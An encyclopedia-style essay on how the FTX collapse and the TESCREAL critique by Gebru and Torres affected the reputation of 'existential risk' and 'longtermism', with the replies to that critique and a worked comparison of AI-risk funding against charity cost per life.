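# The reputation of "existential risk" and "longtermism" after FTX and the TESCREAL critique

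## How existential risk, longtermism and FTX became associated

Existential risk and longtermism are ideas from philosophy that have shaped how people discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Many of the people who developed and spread these ideas belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement and philosophy that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good.

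In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then one of the largest donors to effective altruism (EA), and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Critics of EA soon had a second argument, when the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres used the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of ideologies, including EA and longtermism, that they traced back to eugenics. Some funders and organizations then renamed their programs, while other people deliberately kept using the old terms. People who warn about AI still disagree over whether the vocabulary hurts them and whether dropping it persuades anybody or just looks evasive.

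### The terms and where they come from

"Existential risk" is the oldest of the contested terms and predates both EA and FTX by years. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by their scope (personal, local or global) and their intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, which means they would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom noted that a worldwide Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

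The term "existential risk" covers more than everyone dying. Bostrom divided existential disasters into four kinds and called sudden extinction a "bang". In a "crunch", human life goes on, but humankind never develops into "posthumanity", meaning beings with capacities far beyond ours. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is only a narrow slice of what would have been possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization slowly loses nearly everything we value. A reader with no wish to become posthuman may not see a crunch as catastrophic, so Bostrom's definition relied on a disputable picture of the good future from the beginning. His way of thinking was also somewhat cold. He wrote that the world wars and AIDS, tragic for the people they struck, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. Critics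 could call this callous even without the FTX fraud.

AI did not dominate the subject at that stage. In Bostrom's rough ranking of "bangs" (sudden disasters that cause extinction) by probability, "badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in.

Extinction risk is a narrower term than existential risk and means the risk that all humans die. Global catastrophic risk (GCR) means a risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity survives it. The phrase came into wider use with *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 essay collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe but not extinction, and it would be existential only if civilization never recovered. A worldwide dictatorship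 that lasted forever might be existential without killing anyone.

Effective altruism got its name in 2011, when the people behind two Oxford charities named their joint organization the Centre for Effective Altruism. The early movement spent much of its effort comparing charities that help poor people now. One of its practices, "earning to give", is relevant to the FTX story. It means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income.

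"Longtermism" was the last of these terms to appear. By the mid-2010s many effective altruists cared mainly about the long-run future but had no word for that position. They were usually called "people interested in x-risk reduction", which named a moral outlook after one of its practical conclusions. Joe Carlsmith and the philosopher Toby Ord, who was writing a book on existential risk, began discussions about better terms, and in October 2017 the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill proposed "longtermism". MacAskill later settled on the definition given above, which makes influencing the long-term future *a* key moral priority, and kept "strong longtermism" for the more demanding claim that it is *the* key priority. His book *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, used the weaker version and brought the word to a general audience.

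The word "longtermism" was newer than nearly all the ideas and research it described. *Reasons and Persons*, the 1984 book by the philosopher Derek Parfit, had already weighed the value of far-future lives in discussing human extinction. *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?*, a skeptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum (the movement's main discussion site), argues that longtermism cannot claim research on existential and global catastrophic risk as its own novelty, because that research was already a small field before 2017. This criticism of longtermism also implies that the older field could survive the newer word's disgrace.

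### Ideas that come apart

EA organizations usually presented the ideas together. In an introduction to longtermism, the Centre for Effective Altruism moved from the importance of the future to AI systems "not aligned with human values" and to synthetic pathogens, then sent readers on to Ord's book. Someone who met the ideas this way could easily take them for one doctrine. As a matter of logic, though, there is more than one road to worrying about AI, and there are exits along the way:

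```
The long-term future is a key moral priority (longtermism)
   |-- and AI is the greatest threat to it -----> work on AI risk
   |-- and other things matter more ------------> pandemics, war,


institutions, growth

Everyone alive today could die (extinction risk)
   |-- and AI might be the cause ---------------> work on AI risk
```

A parent can fear that AI will kill her children without having any view about people who might live a million years from now. A longtermist who finds the case about AI weak can spend a career reducing the risk from bioweapons. Neither needs to be an effective altruist. Concern for people alive today is a reason to reduce existential risk, though philosophers dispute whether it is strong enough to justify large sacrifices.

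### The donor and the fund

These ideas became associated with FTX mostly through money. In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022) announced itself as a philanthropic fund for projects that "improve humanity's long-term prospects". It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. Bankman-Fried provided most of the money for its parent, the FTX Foundation. The announcement described his career in the movement's own terms, saying that he had set out at the age of 20 to "earn to give", had worked as a trader and had then founded FTX. Nick Beckstead ran the fund, with a team of Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill. MacAskill, who had proposed the word "longtermism", was now helping to give away Bankman-Fried's money, and his book on the subject appeared six months after the announcement.

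By that summer, the FTX Future Fund (2022) had reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It had given more than 100 outside "regrantors" budgets to distribute, and had accepted 69 of the more than 1,700 applications to its open call. One grant of $15 million went to Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker, for research on global priorities, nuclear weapons policy and "other longtermist issues". Another, of $900,000, paid for a blog prize meant to encourage broader public discussion of effective altruism and longtermism, so FTX money was also helping, in a small way, to spread the vocabulary.

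The same accounts show how loosely longtermism and AI were connected in practice, even at a fund run by committed longtermists:

| Area | Grants and investments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million |
| All areas | 262 | $132 million |

AI received the most grants of any area but only about 15% of the money. That share probably understates the fund's interest in AI, since grants filed under effective altruism or talent could also help people who worked on it. The fund's team used "existential risk" and "longtermism" for different things. When a reader of the launch announcement asked why economic growth was on the fund's list, the team answered that it had "a more robust interest in neglected existential risks, such as AI and bio", but thought growth was good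 "from a longtermist POV".

The grants also tied researchers to FTX, whether or not they ever used the word "longtermism". The Future Fund gave $1.5 million for a Cornell mathematician, Lionel Levine, and collaborators to study AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), and up to $490,000 for a summer program that taught machine learning and AI safety to as many as 100 students.

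### The collapse

The fund's whole team resigned on November 10, 2022, as FTX was failing. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and their colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" behind the fund, and that it would probably be unable to honor many grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

The FTX Future Fund team posted its resignation statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, which led reporters following the story to the movement itself. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) appeared in Fortune by the following morning. Gizmodo Australia (2022) described the fund as one of the movement's most important and explained effective altruism to its readers. Gizmodo's own report on the resignations added that critics worried a focus on "so-called 'longtermism'"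 and on "rogue AI" kept the movement from dealing with present economic and social problems. That objection was not new and had nothing to do with fraud, but readers who first came across longtermism that week found it discussed in the same article as fears about AI and Bankman-Fried's downfall.

Comments under the resignation statement make it hard to argue that Bankman-Fried was a stranger who happened to fund EA. Former employees of Alameda Research, his trading firm, wrote that a group of staff left in 2018 after falling out with him over his management and appetite for risk. One of them had heard that people raised the matter with EA leaders at the time. Another commenter had asked leaders about it in 2021 and learned only that early Alameda was "a hard breakup". A third, from Lightcone, had warned colleagues about his reputation for dishonesty but still took a Future Fund grant for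 the organization, believing it acceptable to take openly given money from people of bad character. These are recollections from a terrible week, some of them secondhand, and they do not settle who knew what. None of the three claimed to have foreseen fraud on this scale.

A jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years the following March, according to AllSides' *Bankman-Fried Appeals Fraud Conviction and 25-Year Sentence* (2024). Bloomberg Government's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026) reports that Kaplan refused him a new trial in April 2026. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on June 12, the same week Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he took the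 case to the Supreme Court, according to Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026), which cites CNN.

On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that the trial judge had wrongly excluded evidence that his investments were sound and that customers would eventually have got their money back. The claim about his investments had some support. FTX had bought a stake in the AI company Anthropic, and White, who writes a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry, notes that its later value substantially helped to repay FTX's customers. The judges held that this made no difference because the fraud was complete once customers' money went to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money", as quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). The case matters for the reputation of "existential risk"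 and "longtermism" mainly because new filings and rulings still bring the donor's name back into the news four years after the collapse.

### What "liability" could mean

People who argue about whether all this damaged the terms "existential risk" and "longtermism" often switch between different kinds of damage, and the answer depends on which kind they mean.

The claim may be that the general public dislikes the term "existential risk" or "longtermism", or has less trust in people who use it. For FTX to be the reason, people would have to know about FTX and connect it with the term. They might also dislike a term because it sounds abstract or grandiose, which would be a good reason to avoid it but not evidence that the scandal had damaged its reputation. Surveys can measure how many people know about FTX and make the connection, and experiments that vary the wording can measure how people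 react to each term.

A different claim concerns a few thousand legislators and their staff, officials, journalists, scientists and donors, who may discount a warning about AI because the person giving it seems to belong to a discredited group. National polls would miss this almost entirely. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found little effect on the general public but passed on reports that people who work in policy were "unusually spooked". The post called this plausible but had no survey of such people, and one of its writers suspected that effective altruists in policy jobs overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's troubles.

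Opponents can also use the association as a political tactic. A lobbyist opposing an AI safety bill can point out that its supporters come from the movement that produced Bankman-Fried, and the supporters must then spend a hearing or an interview discussing him instead of the bill. This can happen even if the public has never heard of longtermism and no official has changed their mind. Opponents' statements are good evidence that they tried this tactic but weak evidence that it worked. Opponents who lacked this label might well have found another.

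Two further losses are easy to confuse with these. Projects shrank or closed because FTX's money was gone, regardless of what anyone thought of the terms they used, and many effective altruists lost trust in their leaders. Both losses harmed the people who warn about AI, and changing the terms could not have repaired either.

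## The TESCREAL critique and the replies to it

FTX damaged the vocabulary through one donor's conduct, whereas the TESCREAL critique concerns the origins of the ideas and does not depend on whether Bankman-Fried was honest. Gebru, who leads the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Torres, a former longtermist, published it in April 2024 as *The TESCREAL bundle*, a paper in the online journal First Monday. They wanted to explain why companies were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that equals or outdoes people at most intellectual work. According to DAIR's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argued that the values behind much of this goal grew out of Anglo-American eugenics.

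### A word that circulated before its paper

The acronym was already public in 2023, well before the paper came out. That year, Torres explained it in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* as a way to avoid repeating seven long words: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, in roughly the order they appeared. Torres was then curating a series of essays for the site called "Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century: New Names, Old Ideas", according to the announcement for Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public event with both inventors of the term. The series title gave readers who accepted it a reason to distrust any later name for these ideas.

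The term spread quickly among technology writers. By the time of Torres's essay, the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat had used or investigated it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, one of its targets, had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reported that some researchers in AI ethics were using the acronym to argue that work on AI alignment lacked moral and intellectual legitimacy. A column in Daily Maverick (2024), a South African news site, repeated the eugenics thesis for general readers. The term now has a Wikipedia article and an entry by Torres in a scholarly reference work.

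None of these writers estimates how many people know the term. A list of outlets is a poor substitute, since readers may soon forget an acronym that a columnist explains to them. The list shows only that journalists, academics and close followers of Silicon Valley took up the term.

### The argument, step by step

The history in the First Monday paper begins with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock. Eugenicists wanted people they considered fit to have more children and people they considered unfit to have none. California forcibly sterilized people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used the state's program as a template, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics and date a second to the 1990s, when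 genetic engineering made it possible in theory to "improve" people within a single generation, as Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

Transhumanism connects the two waves. It is the belief that people can and should use technology to move beyond the limits of human bodies and minds. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. This part of the genealogy is a matter of record. It also extends fairly easily to extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism, which Torres describes as variations on transhumanism. (Extropians expected intelligence and order to grow without limit, singularitarians expected self-improving AI to bring a rupture in history, and cosmists wanted to remake the universe.)

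The line to effective altruism is much less direct. EA began with global poverty, and the philosopher Peter Singer's arguments about famine relief are at least as plausible a source as anything Huxley wrote. *TESCREAL*, Torres's own later reference-work entry, traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as to twentieth-century eugenics.

Gebru and Torres also argue that the old attitudes survived, which is a stronger charge than ancestry alone. Much of their evidence comes from the movements' own documents. On the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, leading figures ranked races by intelligence, and some members worried that the press would brand them neo-eugenicists or neo-Nazis. Nick Bostrom sent a racist email to the same list. He apologized for the email and repudiated it in 2023, but Torres objects that the apology never withdrew its claim about race and intelligence.

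More recently, Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a metric called PELTIV for rating people. By her account, someone with an IQ of 100 would lose points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn them. People who worked on poverty or climate change also scored low, and people who worked on AI scored highest.

Some of the evidence for the critique comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, the founding text of the vocabulary. Globaia notes that the paper listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children and the species would slowly become less intelligent. This is an ugly item to find beside nuclear war, but Bostrom went on to say that IQ scores had been rising and that natural evolution was too slow for the effect to matter before other developments made it moot.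 The passage shows what he thought belonged on a complete list, but it is weak evidence that he feared this outcome.

Jaiswal quotes Gebru and Torres as saying that discriminatory attitudes are "pervasive within the TESCREAL community". A collection of damning quotations cannot show that the attitudes are that common. That would take a survey of members, or at least a sample not chosen for its offensiveness.

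The case for shared people and institutions is stronger. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and LessWrong, the blog around which the rationalist community formed, in 2009. The founders of the AI company DeepMind approached the investor Peter Thiel at his mansion after the 2010 Singularity Summit. Globaia also collects the paper's figures on who paid for what:

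| Source of the money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute | more than $1.6 million |
| Elon Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others | OpenAI | $1 billion pledged |
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million |
| FTX and Alameda Research | Anthropic | $500 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for AI Safety | $5.16 million |

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder associated with EA. FTX provided $500 million of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first year. The connection in the last row is loose. The grant went to the center, but Globaia lists it under Musk's company xAI because the center's executive director advises xAI.

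Torres's definition of a "TESCREAList" widens in a similar way. In the Truthdig essay, Torres first applies the term to someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later to "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies". A person can be linked to a movement by a job, a grant or a marriage without believing any of it, and a reader who starts with the strict definition may not notice the change.

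Gebru and Torres then argue that the seven ideologies share a vision of the future in which technology abolishes suffering and death, and our posthuman descendants spread through space. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, wrote of "paradise engineering", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil promised an end to illness. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 digital people. The quotations are real and clearly resemble one another, but many effective altruists who buy mosquito nets have never wanted this future.

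In the critique, AGI is the means to that future. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the term used as the title of the first book on the subject, which Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited in 2007. Goertzel wanted "transhuman AGI" and went on to write *A Cosmist Manifesto*. Together with the early funding of DeepMind and OpenAI, this history makes a good case that people with these beliefs started the race to build AGI.

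It is harder to say whether TESCREAL beliefs still drive the AI race. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google are after profit and calls TESCREAL the other, "no less integral" part of the explanation. Once Microsoft had put a reported $10 billion into OpenAI, the companies had a financial reason to continue the race even if every transhumanist involved gave up those beliefs.

The paper ends by arguing that engineers test a system against the specific job it is supposed to do, so nobody can design an adequate test for a system that is supposed to do everything. Meta advertised Galactica as able to summarize papers, solve math problems and more, but withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru and Torres therefore ask researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems", such as a tool that detects one crop disease or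 translates one language. This is the most useful part of the paper, and it does not depend on the rest, including the history of eugenics going back to Galton. Many of the people the paper criticizes would also agree that nobody knows how to make general-purpose systems safe.

### What the paper makes of talk about extinction

Gebru and Torres treat utopia and apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin". Both assume the same enormously powerful machine, and both can be used to justify building it, either to reach utopia or to make sure the right people build it first. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* fits this pattern. It warned that the "default outcome" of a misaligned AGI would be doom, but still held that an aligned one should be built. Musk fits it even better, since he signed an open letter in 2023 that called for a pause on giant AI experiments and founded xAI three months later.

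Gebru and Torres argue that talk of extinction lets companies avoid answering for what they have already done. A company that builds AGI can call itself an "AI safety" organization while, in the words Jaiswal quotes, "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability". The harms Gebru and Torres have in mind include the treatment of Kenyan workers, who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labeling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, and the presence of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images used to train image generators. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute about present-day harms such as biometric surveillance, Tegmark answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

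The charge fits a company that warns about its own product, but it fits Yudkowsky badly, because he wants nobody to build the product. Torres also supports a moratorium. The paper gives examples of people who dismiss present harms, but it doesn't measure whether warnings about extinction make the public or legislators care less about those harms.

Torres also objects to the meaning of "existential risk". The Truthdig essay defines it as essentially any event that would prevent us from creating a posthuman utopia full of happy digital people. That is a loaded paraphrase of Bostrom, who also counted the death of everyone, though it fits the "crunch", in which humanity never becomes posthuman. In another Truthdig piece, *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres distinguishes a colloquial sense of the term from a canonical one and ties the canonical sense to TESCREAL. Which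 sense one uses affects how one ranks disasters. Torres cites a study in which three billion people survive a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. To someone concerned mainly with humanity's long-run potential, that war is far less bad than an AI disaster that kills everyone, because its survivors could rebuild.

By Torres's distinction, then, someone who says that AI might kill everyone, and means only that, is not using the suspect concept. The complaint about meaning applies to "existential risk" as philosophers use it and hardly applies to "extinction", though the complaint about companies applies equally to both terms.

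### The replies

The earliest substantial reply came from the left. James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and founded it with Bostrom, wrote *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023) with Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher. They accused the critics of lumping together a complicated set of philosophies and attributing the result to a cabal of Silicon Valley elites. They thought this was both misleading and a political mistake, because it would leave the future to billionaires when the left needed a futurism of its own. They were still making the case in *Are we living in fast times* (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast that opened with the question of what is wrong with the acronym.

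"Conspiracy theory" is too strong a term for the First Monday paper. Conspiracies are secret, and the paper relies on mailing lists, published grants and the boasts of the people involved. The term fits some of the popular writing better. Torres told Truthdig's readers that little about AI "makes sense outside the TESCREAL framework" and that these ideologies had "infiltrated the highest echelons of power". Readers have reason to be somewhat wary of a theory that explains both the people who want to stop AI and the people who want to speed it up, and that predicts adherents of these ideologies will be found in high places.

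Ozy Brennan published a more detailed reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine Asterisk in 2024. Brennan starts by conceding that the concept has a use. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely and Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will get strange quickly, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. Outsiders to Silicon Valley are like the peasant, and the acronym helps explain to them what insiders take for granted.

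Brennan argues that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who joins it. It is not unusual for an effective altruist to accept the arguments about AI and reject transhumanism. Torres also draws alarming conclusions from philosophical thought experiments, such as whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh many certain deaths. Brennan answers that philosophers have always argued about repugnant cases and that there is little sign of anyone acting on these. Torres is alarmed, too, by Yudkowsky's support for military strikes on data centers. Brennan replies that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and that the moratorium Torres favors would also need some kind of force behind it.

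Brennan then directs the charge of utopianism back at Torres, who has called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation" and for an end to economic growth. Brennan asks what would happen to premature babies and people on ventilators in such a world, and concludes that the two sides disagree only about which utopia to build. This argument applies to Torres but not to Gebru, whose request for well-scoped systems is very different from a call to end growth. Brennan acknowledges that the article deals mostly with Torres, who has written more. Brennan barely discusses eugenics or whether anyone can test a general-purpose system, which leaves much of the First Monday paper unanswered.

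Before the replies appeared, the critics had already addressed the objection that the movement is not a monolith. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people working on AGI do not hold these views and may not know how close they are to people who do. They argue that the ideologies drive the AGI race because the people who set its goals and fund it hold them. Torres likewise wrote in 2023 that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views but that the most influential figures often do. However, if the claim covers only founders and funders, it does not justify calling a junior researcher who worries about AI a TESCREAList, as people do. Torres has not retreated from the claim since. The summary of the reference-work entry says that the AGI race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia", and it presents the framework as a way to address root causes where other critics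 address consequences.

Academics have argued about this less than essayists have. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis that names Gebru as a prominent critic, found plenty of skepticism in the media but "hardly any scholarly publications" that developed the skeptical position rigorously. A 2025 article by Torres in a bioethics journal, on whether extinction by superintelligence would be so bad, drew a published response that objected to the steps of its argument but agreed that extinction is a proper subject. Other academic work takes the genealogy as a starting point. For example, *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, argues that the humanity AI safety promises to save leaves out Black and marginalized people.

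### What an origin can prove

Suppose that Gebru and Torres are right about every link in the chain. What follows depends on what one wanted to know.

The eugenicist origins that Torres traces are very little evidence about whether advanced AI could kill everyone. Galton, the founder of eugenics, also gave statistics the ideas of correlation and regression, and nobody rejects a drug trial for that reason. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, calls the inference a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its source, and remarks that by this standard anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. An even better reason to doubt the inference is that Torres gives the same ancestors to Andreessen, who thinks the chance of doom is very low, and Yudkowsky, who thinks doom is close to certain. If those origins counted against Yudkowsky's estimate, they would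 count equally against Andreessen's, but the two cannot both be wrong about whether the danger is large.

The one exception concerns people who believe in the danger only because others have told them a number. Globaia, citing the paper, reports that leading figures put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 16–20 percent or more. If they all learned to think about the subject in the same few places, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and a reader with nothing else to go on should discount it. That is no reason to discount an argument the reader can check, or a warning from someone with a different history, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who became worried late, after a career building neural networks.

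The history of a person or an organization is, however, ordinary evidence about whether to trust them, and their recent conduct counts for more than what their movement's forebears did in 1957. A rating scheme that took points off for an average IQ is a fair reason to doubt its designers' judgment about whose interests matter. A company that sells a technology while warning that it could cause extinction has an obvious conflict of interest, whatever the origins of its ideas. The map of shared founders and funders is also useful, since ten organizations with the same two donors should not count as ten independent voices. These are not reasons to distrust unconnected people who use the same terms.

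*Exploring the anti TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own rhetoric to twentieth-century theological disputes about whether people can build the kingdom of God on earth. If religious origins were enough to discredit a view, the critics' view would be discredited too.

The origin of the ideas matters most in deciding what to fund, because choosing between causes depends on values as well as facts. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. The history of these ideas gives people who would have preferred to fund workers' rights or climate adaptation good reason to ask whether the donors chose AI safety by counting trillions of digital descendants.

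Brennan replies that the values make little difference in practice. People who think AI might drive us extinct within 30 years will put AI first, people who don't will worry more about the climate, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." That is true of someone who thinks the danger is large and near, but much less true of a donor who pays to reduce a danger they consider remote, because that grant makes sense only if the people who might live later count for a great deal.

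## Arguments over whether the case for reducing risk needs longtermism

Brennan's remark that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it" continued an argument effective altruists had begun well before FTX fell. The question was whether wanting to reduce risk from AI or pandemics requires caring about people who will live thousands of years from now. Those who thought it didn't wondered why the movement kept opening with that idea.

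### Doubts before the collapse

Some people doubted the philosophy itself. In January 2022, a philosopher who had just finished Ord's book on existential risk wrote *Against Longtermism* (2022), a blog post rejecting the idea despite feeling its appeal. Others didn't object to the philosophy but didn't want to lead with it. In February, Nanda (2022), who works on AI safety, told effective altruists in *Post 45* of his blog to simplify their pitch to "Holy Shit, X-Risk". He argued that the case for reducing these risks only required believing that AI had at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in one's lifetime, and biological threats at least 0.1%, and that discussing future generations in introductory material was a distraction.

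The best-known version of this argument is the blogger Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, published in April 2022. Alexander had noticed that "long-termism" was becoming the movement's public face, with examples including the FTX Future Fund and MacAskill's forthcoming book. But the danger that worried most longtermists was near-term. He cited a report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that estimate was right, unaligned AI might kill a reader under about 50 and everyone they knew. To Alexander, it seemed perverse to begin by asking that reader to value descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves.

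Alexander also thought that longtermists and "thoughtful short-termists" would rarely disagree in practice. A longtermist might fund a tiny increase in economic growth that compounds over centuries, but he seldom saw one do so. He granted that philosophers whose real motive was the long-term future should say so. He preferred to use "existential risk" with everyone else, because the term immediately names an alarming problem and focuses objections on whether the danger is real. It also avoids the complaint that the speaker doesn't care about people who are suffering now.

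The journalist Matthew Yglesias reached much the same view after reading MacAskill's book, in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022). He imagined someone studying bed nets who discovers a malaria parasite likely to wipe out humanity within our lifetimes. That person would have to convince others that the parasite existed, but would not have to persuade them of the worldview that had led to the research. Yglesias thought the argument about AI likewise joined an extremely controversial factual claim to an uncontroversial moral one.

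### The replies to Alexander

MacAskill replied in the comments under Alexander's post, as the first reviews of his book were coming in. He thought it was very hard to tell which phrase would persuade people without testing, and he cited early message tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organization. The educated public had reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. As names for a risk, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" had done a fair amount better than "existential risk". The testers also asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten dangers, and AI came last.

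This was weak evidence, because MacAskill linked to no results and a reader who looked for them on Rethink Priorities' site found none. The reader also pointed out that two of the three best-scoring messages were mostly about risk anyway. Rethink Priorities has since published framing experiments that provide much better evidence.

MacAskill also argued that people should promote their goals rather than the means they currently favor, because the best means can change. People urged to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which doesn't help if the aim was to spare animals. Similarly, people who join out of fear of imminent AI disaster may leave if AI progress slows, whereas longtermists would look for the next most useful thing to do. He also worried that people who cared only about the present generation might decide that the benefits to them of a well-behaved AI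 were worth the risk, and become accelerationists.

Other commenters disputed the claim that the two views seldom disagree. One gave the example of refuges where a few survivors of a pandemic could start again, which are worth far more to a longtermist than to someone who counts only the lives lost. Another said that "you and everyone you know" is frightening only if the probability is high, and that the arguments for a high probability are fragile. A longtermist can put the risk from AI at one in a thousand over 30 years and still rank it first. A third, who often talked to newcomers, found that they accepted the basics of longtermism more easily than the idea that AI might personally kill them. That impression dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and newcomers' reactions may well have reversed since then.

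### Counting lives

A calculation can make the disagreement fairly precise. The inputs here are illustrative, and only the charity's cost is based on much data.

The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021) estimates, in figures updated in November 2025, that its top charities save a life for $3,500 to $5,500. At $5,000 per life, a donor with $1 billion would save 200,000 people if the price did not rise as the money was spent. The donor could instead fund a project that slightly lowers the chance of human extinction. Its expected benefit is the reduction in that chance multiplied by the number of people whose lives depend on avoiding extinction. That number is about 8 billion if only people now alive count. A longtermist donor would also count future people, say 800 billion, which is a hundred for each person alive today and far fewer than Bostrom's 10^58.

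| Cut in extinction risk for $1 billion | Expected lives saved, people now alive | Expected lives saved, future people included | Better than 200,000 lives from the charity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 80.8 million | Yes on both counts |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 8.08 million | Only with future people |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 808,000 | Only with future people |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 80,800 | No on both counts |

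The project breaks even at a risk reduction of 1 in 40,000 (200,000 divided by 8 billion) for the donor who counts only the living, and at about 1 in 4 million for the longtermist. Both donors should fund the project if the billion reduces the risk by more than 1 in 40,000, and both should buy bed nets if it reduces the risk by less than 1 in 4 million. Longtermism changes the choice only between those two figures. Assuming a larger future widens that range until the longtermist would almost never choose the nets.

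Published guesses fall on both sides of the 1-in-40,000 line. Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse was worth about 7,000 lives, which would cost $30 million to save through charities like GiveWell's. He doubted that longtermists were asking for that much money to achieve so little. Lifland, in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), was less sure. At the same rate, saving as many lives as a 1-in-10,000 cut in risk would cost $3 billion, and one proposed fund aimed to find such cuts for $100 million to $1 billion. The $3 billion figure is only three times the top of that range, a difference well within the error of estimates like these.

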